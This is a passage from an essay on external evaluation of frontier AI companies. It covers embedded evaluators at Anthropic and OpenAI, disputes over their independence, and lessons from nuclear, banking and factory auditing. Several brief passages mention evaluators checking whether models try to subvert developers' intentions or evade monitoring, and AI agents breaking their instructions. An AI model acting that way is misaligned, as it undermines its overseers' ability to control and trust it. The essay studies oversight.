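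In their 2026 paper *Frontier AI Auditing*, former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" for comparing such arrangements. The lowest covers audits with limited time and access, much like the outside tests that companies already commissioned. The highest is continuous checking that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditors, and would be strong enough to support an international treaty. METR's ongoing access at Anthropic goes well beyond a short test of a finished model, but it falls far short of the highest level because it still depends on Anthropic's staff being honest about what exists and where to find it. A six-week pilot with selected documents falls even further short.

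### Is anyone studying the culture?

When Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture, it wrote that embedded evaluators can "assess how a company operates" and "identify blind spots". It expects them to observe models during training, follow decisions about how to build and release them, and speak directly to employees. This resembles fieldwork on safety culture. But Accenture's stated tasks are to test models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards, and someone could do all of these without learning how the company treats an employee who objects to a launch.

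METR's work at Anthropic comes closest to covering safety culture. METR can publish on incidents and on how safeguards operate in practice, and Anthropic wants embedded evaluators to check whether the company keeps its commitments. Incidents are a good starting point for studying culture because an evaluator can ask who noticed first, whom they told and how long it took anyone to act. But METR isn't required to ask those questions, and its published reviews have mostly assessed whether Anthropic's arguments are sound.

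OpenAI's first phase covers models, tests and monitoring. Apollo will assess four claims: that training gave the models no incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind it. METR will look for failures in a large training run that OpenAI's existing tests and monitors may have missed. If METR finds one, the next question would be why nobody at OpenAI had looked there, which is outside the assessment's stated subject.

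Anthropic requires outside evaluators to have expertise, independence, enough access to assess the risk, and freedom to publish. It defines expertise as knowledge of how to test advanced models, including how a model might fake good behaviour. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, similarly argues that reviewers need skills suited to the systems they assess, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They are right about the technical work, but none of Anthropic's conditions calls for anyone who knows how to study an organisation. A researcher who is excellent at finding deception in a model may have no special skill at noticing it among people in a meeting.

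Technical reviews have still produced some evidence about culture as a by-product. METR's work on Anthropic showed that staff gave a wrong answer about training and corrected it when METR asked for details, that someone counted a missing survey answer as a "no", and that a public report was worded more confidently than the private one. The wrong answer about training counts against Anthropic, but the correction counts in its favor, because a more defensive company would have stood by its original answer. Transluce may produce similar evidence. It has promised to publish which requests for access OpenAI approved and which it declined, and the refusals would help show how open the company is, whatever the test results.

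These observations are scattered, and all of them come from staff who were preparing documents for an outside reader. They reveal much less about how the same people behave when a launch is late and nobody expects an outsider to check. The six METR evaluators at Anthropic can now observe this too, if they spend some of their time on it.

### The dispute over METR's independence

Not everyone thinks METR should have the job. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not a meaningful check, mainly because the two organisations are too close. The essay appeared on 16 September, a month before Anthropic published its terms.

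METR itself has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties like these would have to withdraw from an audit, and suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest in public.

Gyges also objects to METR's funding. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free tokens, the units in which the companies sell use of their models. Gyges does not suspect METR of reselling the tokens, but values them in the millions of dollars and does not think an organisation that accepts them is independent. Gyges traces another $10 million of METR's recent funding through a RAND Corporation programme to Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker whose main donors have invested in Anthropic.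 Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges suspects that Coefficient gave RAND the money on the understanding that METR would receive it, but concedes that there is no proof.

The essay's remaining objections are about power. METR has about 35 employees, and Gyges thinks only a small fraction of them evaluate models, while Anthropic employs thousands. Anthropic can also remove METR whenever it likes. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors.

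Anthropic's October terms address some of this. METR can now publish without the company's approval, which it could not do before, and the team works under an enforceable contract. 春夏冬 adds that the contract separates the six evaluators from the rest of METR, including those who work with Anthropic on other projects. But this separation is meant to protect Anthropic's secrets, and it does nothing to stop the evaluators' friendships with the people they are judging from affecting their judgement.

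Anthropic wrote in September that evaluators make its accountability easier to verify without reducing it, and that it remains responsible for the safety of its models. METR staff had warned people years earlier not to assume that METR officially oversees the AI companies and would tell the public if anything were badly wrong. They had also said that the companies' reluctance to give access limited outside evaluation more than METR's size did. That was a fair reply to the complaint about staffing when METR had little access, but its size matters more now that it has six people inside a company of thousands. METR can afford to grow, having secured commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

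METR's published work is probably the best evidence on whether it is too close to Anthropic. METR called the company's evidence inadequate in May, and in October it credited the low risk to the models' limitations. A captured evaluator would hardly have written either. In all three reviews described above, though, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was low. That may be because the risk really was low, which METR's own tests supported in at least one case. A harder test will come when METR believes a model is dangerous and Anthropic wants to release it.

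Gyges's most serious objection concerns the social ties between METR's staff and Anthropic's. These ties are more likely to lead METR's staff to share Anthropic's sense of what is reasonable than to make them hide something. Sandra Harding saw the same weakness in checks by like-minded colleagues. A review of conflicts of interest would reveal these friendships, but it would not bring in anyone who thinks differently. For that, Anthropic would also need an evaluator from outside the AI safety community.

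Accenture fits that description and has far more staff than METR, but it has conflicts of its own. In December 2025 Anthropic (2025) announced an Accenture Anthropic Business Group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture professionals to use Claude. Accenture sells its clients help with Claude, so it has an interest in Claude's reputation for safety. Anthropic is also paying Accenture for the evaluation. Anthropic would prefer the money to come from a pooled fund or from government, but neither kind of funding exists yet. Accenture may meet Anthropic's definition of independence because it is too large to depend on Anthropic, but these conflicts probably still give reason to doubt its independence.

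### The dispute over OpenAI's terms

OpenAI's critics respect the evaluators it chose, and most of the criticism has been about what those evaluators are allowed to do. Mowshowitz was glad that the company had voluntarily admitted four credible organisations. But he argued that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge, since OpenAI's announcement presented it as fulfilling the White House Accord and left out the stronger promise of 12 September. He hopes the pilot will lead to fuller access. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

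Transluce's own description supports part of his case. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It calls the pilot a first step, and it and OpenAI have agreed to aim for a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, though they have not settled the details. Transluce also accepts that embedded assessments cannot replace other forms of public oversight, and will continue its fully public research.

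Apollo defends its terms by pointing to what it can disclose. In the statement Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo promises two reports covering its methods, its conclusions and the questions it could not assess. It can also explain how redactions affect its conclusions, which should stop OpenAI from quietly turning a critical report into a favourable one. But this would help readers much less if the most important finding came from a conversation that OpenAI declined to confirm.

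Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also mentions a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined, believing it could be more valuable on its own. Goodfire may well help OpenAI find problems in its models, perhaps more quickly than an evaluator who has to write public reports, but work done mainly for a company's researchers gives the public little independent information about the company.

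All these arrangements are voluntary, and evaluators negotiate knowing that a company that dislikes their first report can offer narrower terms for the second. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic aims to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. Gyges would presumably want the proposal to include a legal right for evaluators to stay even when the company wants them to leave.

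## What inspectors and auditors catch in nuclear power, banking and manufacturing

Government inspectors have worked inside nuclear plants and large banks in the United States for decades. The companies cannot ask them to leave, and they have legal powers that no evaluator at an AI company has, but they have still missed serious problems they were in a position to see. Factories more often hire private auditors, under terms closer to those at AI companies. Economists have checked some of these auditors' reports against independent measurements, which apparently nobody has done for evaluators of AI companies.

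### Two kinds of inspector at a nuclear plant

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear plants, has stationed resident inspectors at them since the late 1970s. A site normally has at least two, who have an office there and live nearby. They walk through the buildings, sit in on meetings, watch repairs and read the reports that staff file when something looks wrong. Federal rules give them access without notice and forbid staff to warn one another that an inspector has arrived. The inspectors report to an NRC regional office, and the agency publishes their findings and can fine the owner or order the plant to shut down.

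An inspector who lives for years in a small town may find it awkward to criticise people whose children go to school with hers. The main worry is capture, in which overseers come to share the interests or outlook of those they oversee. The NRC therefore limits inspectors to seven years at one site. The Italian cities in Simmel's essay limited their imported judges to a year or less, but inspectors need more time to learn a nuclear plant than those judges needed to understand a dispute between two families.

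The nuclear industry also inspects itself. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, plant owners founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years, including experienced staff on loan from other plants. The team spends about two weeks watching crews at work and judges them against the best practice in the industry rather than the legal minimum. INPO grades the plant and reports to the plant's senior managers, but does not make the report public.

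The grade still matters to the owner because the industry's mutual insurer considers it when setting premiums, and chief executives find out how their plants compare with others. The executives also have a reason to care about one another's plants, because a serious accident at one could turn the public against them all. AI companies have a similar reason, but unlike most American utilities when INPO began, they compete with one another for customers and researchers. An OpenAI engineer on loan to Anthropic to review its safety would also learn a great deal about its other work.

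### What everyone missed at Davis-Besse

On 5 March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a hole in the lid of the steel vessel that holds the reactor. The US Energy Department's summary, *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, puts its area at 20 to 30 square inches. The hole went through more than six inches of carbon steel, down to a thin stainless steel lining not designed to hold the reactor's pressure. The workers found it by chance while repairing cracks in a nozzle, one of the tubes that pass through the lid.

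Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through the reactor's cracked nozzle for years, and the acid had eaten away the steel around it. All three groups of observers could have noticed the signs.

Plant staff saw the most evidence of corrosion at Davis-Besse but did not recognize what it meant. Argonne National Laboratory's *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation* lists the early signs. Boric acid and fine particles of rust were clogging the filters of the radiation monitors, acid deposits were building up on the fins of the air coolers, and large amounts lay on the lid of the reactor vessel. By late 2001, staff were changing the filters every couple of days, though they had once lasted about a month. Staff dealt with each problem separately, by cleaning the coolers, replacing the filters and bringing in extra equipment to clean the air.

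Staff also had an innocent explanation for the deposits, which they assumed came from joints above the lid that had leaked before. To check, they would have had to clean the lid and inspect the bare metal, which was difficult because they could reach it only through small openings. For about a decade, managers had postponed a plan to cut larger openings. During the refuelling shutdown of 2000, staff removed some of the deposits, ran out of time and restarted the reactor.

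The resident inspectors had some of the same evidence. During the 2000 shutdown, an NRC resident inspector saw a photograph of rust and boric acid on the lid. The GAO, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, reproduced the photograph in its 2004 report on the case and concluded that the inspectors had information pointing to a problem but were not alarmed by it. The inspector had an office at the plant but did not know enough about what boric acid does to steel. The NRC later trained its inspectors on the subject.

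INPO's reviewers visited Davis-Besse in those years too. Their reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether any reviewer questioned the deposits, but no review led anyone to the hole. INPO's job includes spreading lessons from one plant to the others. The NRC's task force on the incident, whose conclusions Argonne National Laboratory reprints, blamed the NRC, the plant and the industry for failing to follow up on relevant experience elsewhere. A French plant had found a leaking nozzle in 1991.

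Plant staff, regulators and others in the industry also generally shared the assumption that boric acid on a hot lid would dry into crystals and do little harm. Sandra Harding's warning about checkers who share a bias applies here. The NRC's inspectors were independent of the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, but they had learned about reactors from the same body of knowledge as the people they inspected.

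By autumn 2001 the NRC had reason to suspect Davis-Besse in particular, because other plants of similar design had cracked nozzles. Its staff drafted an order to shut the plant for inspection by the end of the year. FirstEnergy objected, and the agency let the plant run until mid-February. NIRS's *Davis-Besse* (2003), a presentation to the commissioners by an anti-nuclear campaign group, attacks them for dropping the order. The NRC's own inspector general also criticized the decision, finding that the wish to spare FirstEnergy the cost had influenced it and that the agency had in effect demanded absolute proof of danger before it would act. Thiokol's engineers had faced the same demand the night before Challenger's launch.

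FirstEnergy had also given the NRC false information about its earlier inspections of the lid, and in 2006 it paid $28 million to settle a criminal investigation. An inspector who relies on a company's account of its own checks can be misled even though lying to inspectors is illegal, although the threat of prosecution presumably makes this rarer.

The NRC treated the organisation as part of the cause of the hole in the lid. It let the plant restart in 2004 on condition that outside organisations assess it every year for five years in four areas, including safety culture. The NRC says it reviewed all 20 assessments and was not satisfied until 2009 that FirstEnergy had dealt with its organisational problems. That was seven years after workers found the hole, and fixing the lid had taken a small fraction of that time.

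The GAO wanted the NRC to assess safety culture at every plant so that it could notice a decline before something broke. The NRC at first resisted because it considered such judgements too subjective for routine inspections, but in 2006 it began to include aspects of safety culture in its regular oversight. Before then, its inspectors had mostly judged equipment and procedures and inferred the state of a plant's safety culture from them.

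### Examiners inside banks

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) cited banking as a precedent for embedded evaluators. The Federal Reserve and other agencies assign teams of examiners to each of the largest American banks, and some examiners have worked from desks inside the banks. They can see internal systems and question staff. They look at how much the bank could lose on its loans and trades, whether it has enough capital to survive those losses, and whether its managers control the risks. They report to their own agency and to the bank's management and directors. The public cannot read the reports, and the bank is not allowed to reveal the grade it receives.

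After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York wanted to know why its examiners had not stopped banks from taking such large risks. Its president, William Dudley, called David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University who had been a banker in the 1980s (Common Dreams, 2014, reprinting a ProPublica investigation). Beim (2014) told the Senate that he had done an earlier study for the New York Fed in 1997, which recommended that examiners spend more time understanding each bank's business and monitor it continuously rather than examine it once a year. He believed that the study had significantly changed how examiners worked.

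So when Beim returned in 2009, he was partly examining the results of his own advice. His team could ask about anything, and because the report was for internal use, they had no reason to soften it. Muckraker Farm's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014), which quotes from the same investigation, summarises the findings. Examiners were afraid of making a mistake or contradicting a superior, so they didn't speak up. Managers made decisions by consensus and put findings through so many layers of review that little of their substance remained. Several staff thought that supervisors had shown "excessive deference to banks" and had been less aggressive as a result. One supervisor told the team that he had seen capture set in within three weeks of starting the job.

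Three weeks is too short for friendship or the hope of a job to explain much. The supervisor may have been describing habits that newcomers pick up from their colleagues, such as not asking certain questions. If so, moving an examiner to another bank would help only if the next team had better habits. But Beim relied on interviews and did not measure how many problems the examiners had found and then dropped. His 1997 advice may also have been right. Closer contact could have helped examiners understand the banks while making them more reluctant to confront the banks.

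Beim recommended that the New York Fed hire people who would challenge the consensus. A commission investigating the financial crisis made his report public in 2011.

### Carmen Segarra and the New York Fed

After Beim's review, the New York Fed hired examiners including Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with experience in bank compliance. She started in October 2011 and joined its team at Goldman Sachs, where she examined how the bank handled conflicts of interest, such as advising one company on a sale while owning a stake in the buyer. She concluded that Goldman had no firm-wide conflict-of-interest policy that met the Federal Reserve's guidance.

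Segarra's superiors disagreed. Goldman had some written rules on the subject, and the senior Fed official at the bank pressed her to drop her view that Goldman had no policy at all. According to Muckraker Farm, she offered to review the evidence with more senior staff and said she would accept being overruled once she had submitted her findings. The New York Fed dismissed her in May 2012, after about seven months.

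She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings and conversations. ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* used the recordings in 2014. In one exchange, she brought up a Goldman employee's remark that some consumer laws do not apply to clients who are rich enough, and a colleague from the Fed suggested that she had not heard it. The recordings show examiners worrying about how Goldman would take their questions, much as Beim had described three years earlier.

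The New York Fed categorically rejected the allegations about the integrity of its supervision and said it had fired Segarra for her performance, not for raising concerns. Goldman said it had long had a comprehensive approach to conflicts of interest. A court dismissed Segarra's lawsuit without deciding who was right about the policy. The law she relied on protects bank examiners who report a possible breach of a law or regulation, and the judge held that the Federal Reserve's guidance was neither. Staff at AI companies who want to report a weak safety culture have a similar difficulty under California's SB 53.

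The recordings are better evidence than most dismissed employees can offer, but they do not settle the dispute. Segarra chose what to record, and journalists chose what to broadcast. Her superiors may have been right that "no policy" was an exaggeration. But she was willing to be overruled, so they could have sent her finding to the people above them with their objections attached, and those people would have known that an examiner at Goldman had reached a different conclusion.

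Fear of speaking up persisted after Segarra's case. Federal Reserve OIG (2016), a report by the central bank's internal watchdog, examined why some staff who supervised large banks still kept their views to themselves. The causes included fear of retaliation in performance reviews, a belief that nothing would happen, and an expectation that people must be completely sure before they speak. That expectation is especially damaging in an overseer, because the early signs of trouble are usually ambiguous. Segarra and Beim's interviewees worked for an agency that no bank could dismiss, but they could still lose favour with their own managers. So could a junior evaluator at METR or Apollo who disagrees with her team.

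### What bank examiners have that AI evaluators lack

Julie Andersen Hill, a bank regulation specialist and dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, doubts that Amodei's comparison holds. 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), based on a CNBC report, gives her reasons. Regulators can make a bank stop a line of business, limit its growth, force management changes and, in extreme cases, close it. The evaluators Amodei described can investigate and publish. If a company also chooses its evaluators, limits what they see and can ignore them, Hill thinks the arrangement looks much like an internal compliance department, which the company could set up on its own.

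| | Examiner in a large American bank | Embedded evaluator in an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Right to be there | The law | An agreement with the company |
| Who selects them | A government agency | The company |
| Standard they apply | Laws, regulations and written guidance | None that the industry has agreed on |
| What follows from a bad finding | The agency can order changes | The company decides |
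| If staff lie to them | Possible prosecution | No specific law on the subject |
| Moving to the company afterwards | Senior examiners must wait a year | No legal restriction |
| Telling the public | Usually forbidden | Often allowed, subject to redactions |

The AI evaluators have the advantage in the last row. If METR thinks Anthropic's argument is weak, anyone can read why, whereas Segarra's finding might never have become public if she had not recorded her colleagues. Publication also gives evaluators some influence without legal powers. Albert Ziegler, who leads AI evaluation at the security company XBOW, accepts that his team cannot veto a launch, but says it can find risks the developer missed, so that the company knows about them when it decides. This influence is useful, but it depends on managers caring whether others see them ignore a warning.

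Hill considers the lack of a standard a problem in itself, because examiners need rules that limit them as well as the bank. Christina Ho, a former member of the board that oversees the auditors of American companies, adds that few people can currently check an AI system itself, as opposed to the paperwork on how its developers built it.

Legal powers also do little if the people who hold them hesitate to use them. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that supervisors had failed to appreciate how vulnerable the bank was and had not done enough to make it fix the problems they did find. Hill concedes that supervisors have failed to prevent major collapses and are often accused of being too close to the banks. She adds that constant supervision is expensive,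 which gives large firms that can afford it an advantage over smaller rivals, and an AI start-up might reasonably suspect that Anthropic is aware of this advantage.

Governments can also weaken such powers. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators in October 2026 to drop recent policies that make it harder for examiners to formally criticise banks. She worried that the limits would slow the response to cyberattacks that use AI.

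Congress could close some of the gap between bank examiners and AI evaluators. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists embedded evaluators among five principles for a federal law on frontier AI. A law could give evaluators a right to stay and penalise people who deceive them, but it would also have to specify what happens when evaluators find a problem. Deborah Raji, who studies the auditing of algorithms at the University of California, Berkeley, told CNBC that an audit with no consequences is "audit washing". She wants a body independent of the companies to decide who may evaluate, what they may examine and where they must report their findings.

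### The Gujarat experiment

Investigations like those into Davis-Besse and the New York Fed work backwards from a failure, so they cannot show how often overseers miss things or which change would have helped. The best evidence on both comes from industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what happens when a plant no longer chooses and pays its own auditor.

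Gujarat had required many polluting plants to hire private auditors since 1996. The auditors were supposed to measure air and water pollution during the year and report to the state's pollution regulator. Before the experiment began, regulators, auditors and plants all agreed that the reports were unreliable. An audit often cost less than taking the measurements would have, so some auditors had probably not taken any.

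The experiment covered 473 plants in and around Ahmedabad and Surat and ran through 2009 and 2010. The researchers picked 233 plants at random for a new audit system and left the other 240 under the existing one. Under the new system, they randomly assigned an auditor to each plant and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool. Technical staff from independent agencies then repeated the measurements at a random 20 percent of the audited sites. In the second year, auditors also earned a bonus for accuracy.

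The researchers also had independent measurements from plants under the old system, so they could tell how much its auditors were hiding. The auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit, but the independent readings did not. For dust and other airborne particles, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants were over the limit, while the independent measurements showed 59 percent.

Under the new system, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the pollution limit. Some worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully under the new rules while still distorting their results under the old ones. They evidently already knew how to measure pollution, so better training would have done little. Hiring more honest auditors would also have done little if the old incentives had stayed in place.

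About six months after the last audits, the plants' emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's. That is roughly enough to make a plant in the middle of the range cleaner than 58 percent of plants. The worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator, made most of the reduction.

The researchers changed how auditors were assigned, paid and checked all at once, so nobody can tell how much each change contributed. Anthropic's wish for a pooled fund to pay evaluators resembles the change in pay. It is unknown whether such a fund would achieve much if the company still chose the evaluator and nobody repeated the work to check it.

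A second experiment, run alongside the first, tested extra government inspections. Retired staff of the regulator inspected a random half of a larger group of plants, roughly doubling the number of inspections from two to four a year. The regulator cited these plants for more violations and threatened more of them with closure, but their pollution did not fall significantly, according to a preliminary analysis that Duflo and colleagues published in 2013. The researchers thought plants did not respond because there were still too many steps between an inspection and a penalty.

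### Seventeen thousand factory audits

Many Western brands send auditors to the factories that make their clothes, toys and electronics to check for child labour, unpaid overtime, blocked fire exits and similar abuses. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), by Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill, examined whether the number of violations reported depended on who did the audit. It analysed nearly 17,000 audits that one large auditing company had carried out in 66 countries.

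Audit teams reported fewer violations at a factory if one of their members had audited it before. They also reported fewer if they had less training or experience, if all of them were men, or if the factory, rather than the brand that bought from it, had paid for the audit.

Fewer reported violations might mean that a factory had improved since the auditor's last visit. Short, Toffel and Hugill allowed for this by controlling for the number of earlier audits at each factory, so they could compare a second audit by a returning auditor with a second audit by a new one. But the auditors were not assigned at random, and no one went back to count the violations they missed. A brand might send its best-trained teams to the factories it trusts least, and those teams would then find more violations regardless of their skill. The study is therefore weaker evidence of causation than the Gujarat experiment,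 though it covers far more countries and kinds of problem.

Auditors who had seen many factories found more problems, but auditors found fewer when they returned to the same factory. These results suggest rotating people between sites while keeping them in the profession, as the NRC does with its resident inspectors. The result on repeat visits also gives some support to Schutz's idea that a stranger notices what a regular visitor no longer does. However, it is impossible to tell from the audit records whether returning auditors had stopped seeing the blocked exits or had become too friendly with the manager to write them down.

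Rotation would be harder between AI companies, because each worries that an evaluator will carry its secrets to the next. The separation between Anthropic's six evaluators and the rest of METR would also make it harder to move one of them to OpenAI after a year. Raji complains that METR has worked mainly with these two companies for years with almost no duty to rotate. Replacing METR entirely every few years would lose knowledge that very few people have. It might be more practical to keep METR but rotate its evaluators, with a waiting period and an overlap of a month or two.

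### From pollution to safety culture

Both manufacturing studies measured things an auditor can count. Duflo and colleagues measured what came out of the chimneys and drains, and the factory study counted violations on paper. Neither measured what managers believed or how they treated a worker who complained. A plant in Gujarat may have cut its pollution only because the owner feared a fine, which would have been good enough for the neighbours. The same motive would be less reassuring at an AI company, where staff have to deal with dangers that no inspector has thought to measure yet.

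Re-checking is probably the easiest lesson to apply. A second organisation could repeat a random fifth of an evaluator's tests on a model, or read the same confidential files and reach its own conclusion before seeing the evaluator's. If the evaluator doesn't know which parts will be repeated, it has a reason to do all of them carefully. Interviews are harder to re-check because an employee may sincerely give two interviewers different answers.

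Evaluators could be assigned at random, but this would be awkward. In Gujarat many auditors could do the same job, whereas an evaluator who specialises in the inner workings of models cannot easily replace one who specialises in biological weapons. An independent body could still choose from a short list of qualified evaluators without asking the company which it preferred. This would remove much of the evaluators' incentive to please the company in order to be invited back.

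An evaluator could also learn about culture by applying the Gujarat method to the company's own reporting. Suppose she draws a random sample of last month's records of AI agents at work, finds 40 cases in which an agent broke its instructions, and checks the company's incident log for them. If staff had recorded 35, they are looking for problems and writing them down. If they had recorded six, she could show their managers the figure and ask the staff closest to the other 34 cases whether they had missed them, thought them normal or learned that nobody wanted to hear about them.

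## How staff knowledge reaches outsiders: surveys, confidential reports and interviews

An engineer who left an AI agent's misbehavior out of the incident log may know that her manager prefers a short log. She is unlikely to tell an evaluator this if the manager will find out who said it. Other industries have had decades to work out how to get such knowledge from people with good reasons to withhold it. They mostly use anonymous questionnaires, private interviews and confidential reporting systems outside the employer's control.

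### The Baker Panel on BP's refineries

On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates such accidents, urged BP to set up an independent panel on the safety culture of its five American refineries. James Baker, a former secretary of state, chaired the panel. Its members included a union safety official and a retired admiral who had run the US Navy's nuclear reactor programme, so they were unlikely to share all the same assumptions.

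The panel reported in January 2007. About 7,500 employees and contractors answered its questionnaire, and its team interviewed more than 700 people, from hourly workers to senior managers. The questions were about process safety, the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic leaks. BP had paid more attention to personal safety, such as preventing falls and vehicle accidents, and its managers had taken a falling injury rate to mean that process safety was sound too. In 2004, the year before the explosion, Texas City had the lowest injury rate in its history.

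Managers generally took a more favourable view of process safety than the operators and maintenance workers, who were more exposed to equipment failures. The panel concluded that BP had not established trust and open communication between managers and workers at Texas City, Toledo or Whiting, though Texas City and Whiting seemed to be improving. The Cherry Point refinery in Washington State did much better, although it had the same owner and corporate policies.

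The finding about Toledo was probably the most useful, because no comparable disaster had drawn attention to that refinery. A fire there killed two workers in 2022, but it came fifteen years after the finding, too late to count as a test of the panel's judgement.

BP had also received a warning of this kind before the explosion. In late 2004 the manager of the Texas City refinery hired a consultancy, Telos, to study its culture. Telos collected 1,080 questionnaires and interviewed 112 people. It reported in January 2005 that it had never seen a site where so many hourly workers felt they could die at work that day. The refinery exploded two months later, which left very little time to repair years of neglect.

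### The expert panel on Boeing

After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, Congress told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to convene a panel of outside experts on the company's safety culture. The panel reported in February 2024, a few weeks after the cover of an unused door blew off another 737 MAX in flight. The experts drew on seven surveys, more than 250 interviews and over 4,000 pages of company documents, and met employees at six Boeing sites.

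They found a "disconnect" between senior managers and other staff on safety culture. Boeing had policies, training and a channel for reporting concerns, but many employees could not explain how these were supposed to work, and some doubted that the channel would protect them from retaliation. Someone who had read only the company's documents would not have learned of these doubts.

The panel also looked at Boeing engineers who check designs on the FAA's behalf while Boeing pays their salaries. Boeing had reorganised the group to protect its members from pressure. The panel agreed that this had helped, but found that managers could still retaliate through pay and the rankings used to decide whom to furlough. An engineer who has just had a disappointing pay rise and can't prove why may answer "no" if an interviewer asks only whether managers punish people for objecting.

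Both panels arrived after people had died, which probably made access easier and employees more willing to talk. Neither result shows that a similar panel would get equally frank answers at a company whose staff believe things are going well.

### How well questionnaires predict accidents

Psychologists have combined many studies of safety climate, or what staff say about safety. They usually report correlations, where 0 means no relationship and −1 would mean that injuries fall perfectly in step as scores rise. Michael Christian and colleagues pooled 90 studies of workplace safety in 2009 and found a correlation of about −0.39 between a group's shared safety climate and its accidents and injuries. The correlation for one person's own view of the climate was only −0.14. This suggests that a questionnaire is more informative about a team than about any one of its members.

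Some of that relationship runs in the opposite direction, because people who have just seen a colleague hurt tend to rate safety lower. Jeremy Beus and colleagues measured the two directions separately in 2010. Climate scores predicted later injuries with a correlation of about −0.24, which means that differences in climate account for about 6 percent of the variation in injuries. Injuries predicted later climate scores slightly better, at about −0.29. Climate scores predicted injuries less well when researchers counted injuries over longer periods. Workers' belief that managers were committed to safety predicted injuries more reliably than any other topic in the questionnaires.

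These studies mostly counted ordinary workplace injuries, which are common enough to analyse, unlike explosions. Texas City shows that injury counts can be a badly misleading substitute. A 2014 study by Stephanie Morrow and colleagues is more relevant here because it compared survey answers from 2,876 staff at 63 American nuclear sites with measures of how safely the plants were running. Sites with better scores tended to perform better at the time, but the evidence that scores predicted later performance was weaker.

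Nobody could do the same for frontier developers yet, because there are too few of them for a meaningful correlation and there is no agreed count of failures to compare with the scores. A high score at OpenAI or Anthropic would therefore be weak evidence that the company is safe.

Questionnaires are better used to compare groups within a company, as the Baker Panel's results suggest. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees. Of the 960 who work far from model launches, 95 percent say they can raise safety concerns without fear, but only half of the 40 who test new models say the same. The company could truthfully announce that 93 percent of its staff feel able to raise concerns, well above the 70 percent that the Future of Life Institute treats as best practice, even though 20 of the people best placed to stop a bad launch are afraid to speak. An outside body should therefore publish results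 by type of work, as long as each group is large enough that managers cannot identify anyone.

### Coached answers

Companies can also coach staff on what to tell outsiders. In 2006 BusinessWeek described a Chinese pen factory that had failed three audits of its pay and working hours and would lose its contract with Walmart if it failed a fourth. It passed after hiring a consultant, who explained how to create convincing false records, prepared managers for the auditors' questions, and advised them to keep workers with grievances away from the building on the day of the audit.

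A frontier developer could raise its survey scores without telling staff to lie. An executive could remind staff before a survey that competitors will read the results, or a manager could mention that last year's low score led to a month of meetings for the team. Employees who own shares in the company may give higher scores even without a reminder.

Coaching works best on questions with an obvious right answer, such as "Can you raise concerns?" It is much harder to prepare a whole team for "What happened the last time someone wanted to delay a launch?", especially if the interviewer asks five people separately and compares their answers. The interviewer also has to choose the five, because a list of volunteers from the communications department would defeat the purpose. METR's 2025 appeal for volunteers on Anthropic's Slack was better, but it could recruit only people willing to come forward.

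However, detailed questions put respondents at more risk than tick-box questions do, because a story about a particular meeting could only have come from someone who was there.

### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

American aviation has had to solve this problem for people who could lose their licences. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Its crew had misunderstood what the controllers' clearance allowed. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. They reported it, and United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach pilots at TWA.

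The FAA set up a national reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which runs aeronautical research but cannot punish pilots, took over collecting the reports. The FAA still pays for the Aviation Safety Reporting System but does not see who submits the reports.

Airline pilots file most of the reports, but air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics, dispatchers and private pilots can also use the system. It has received around 100,000 reports a year in recent years. Most describe something that went wrong without causing an accident, often through the reporter's own mistake, such as flying at the wrong altitude or misreading an instruction.

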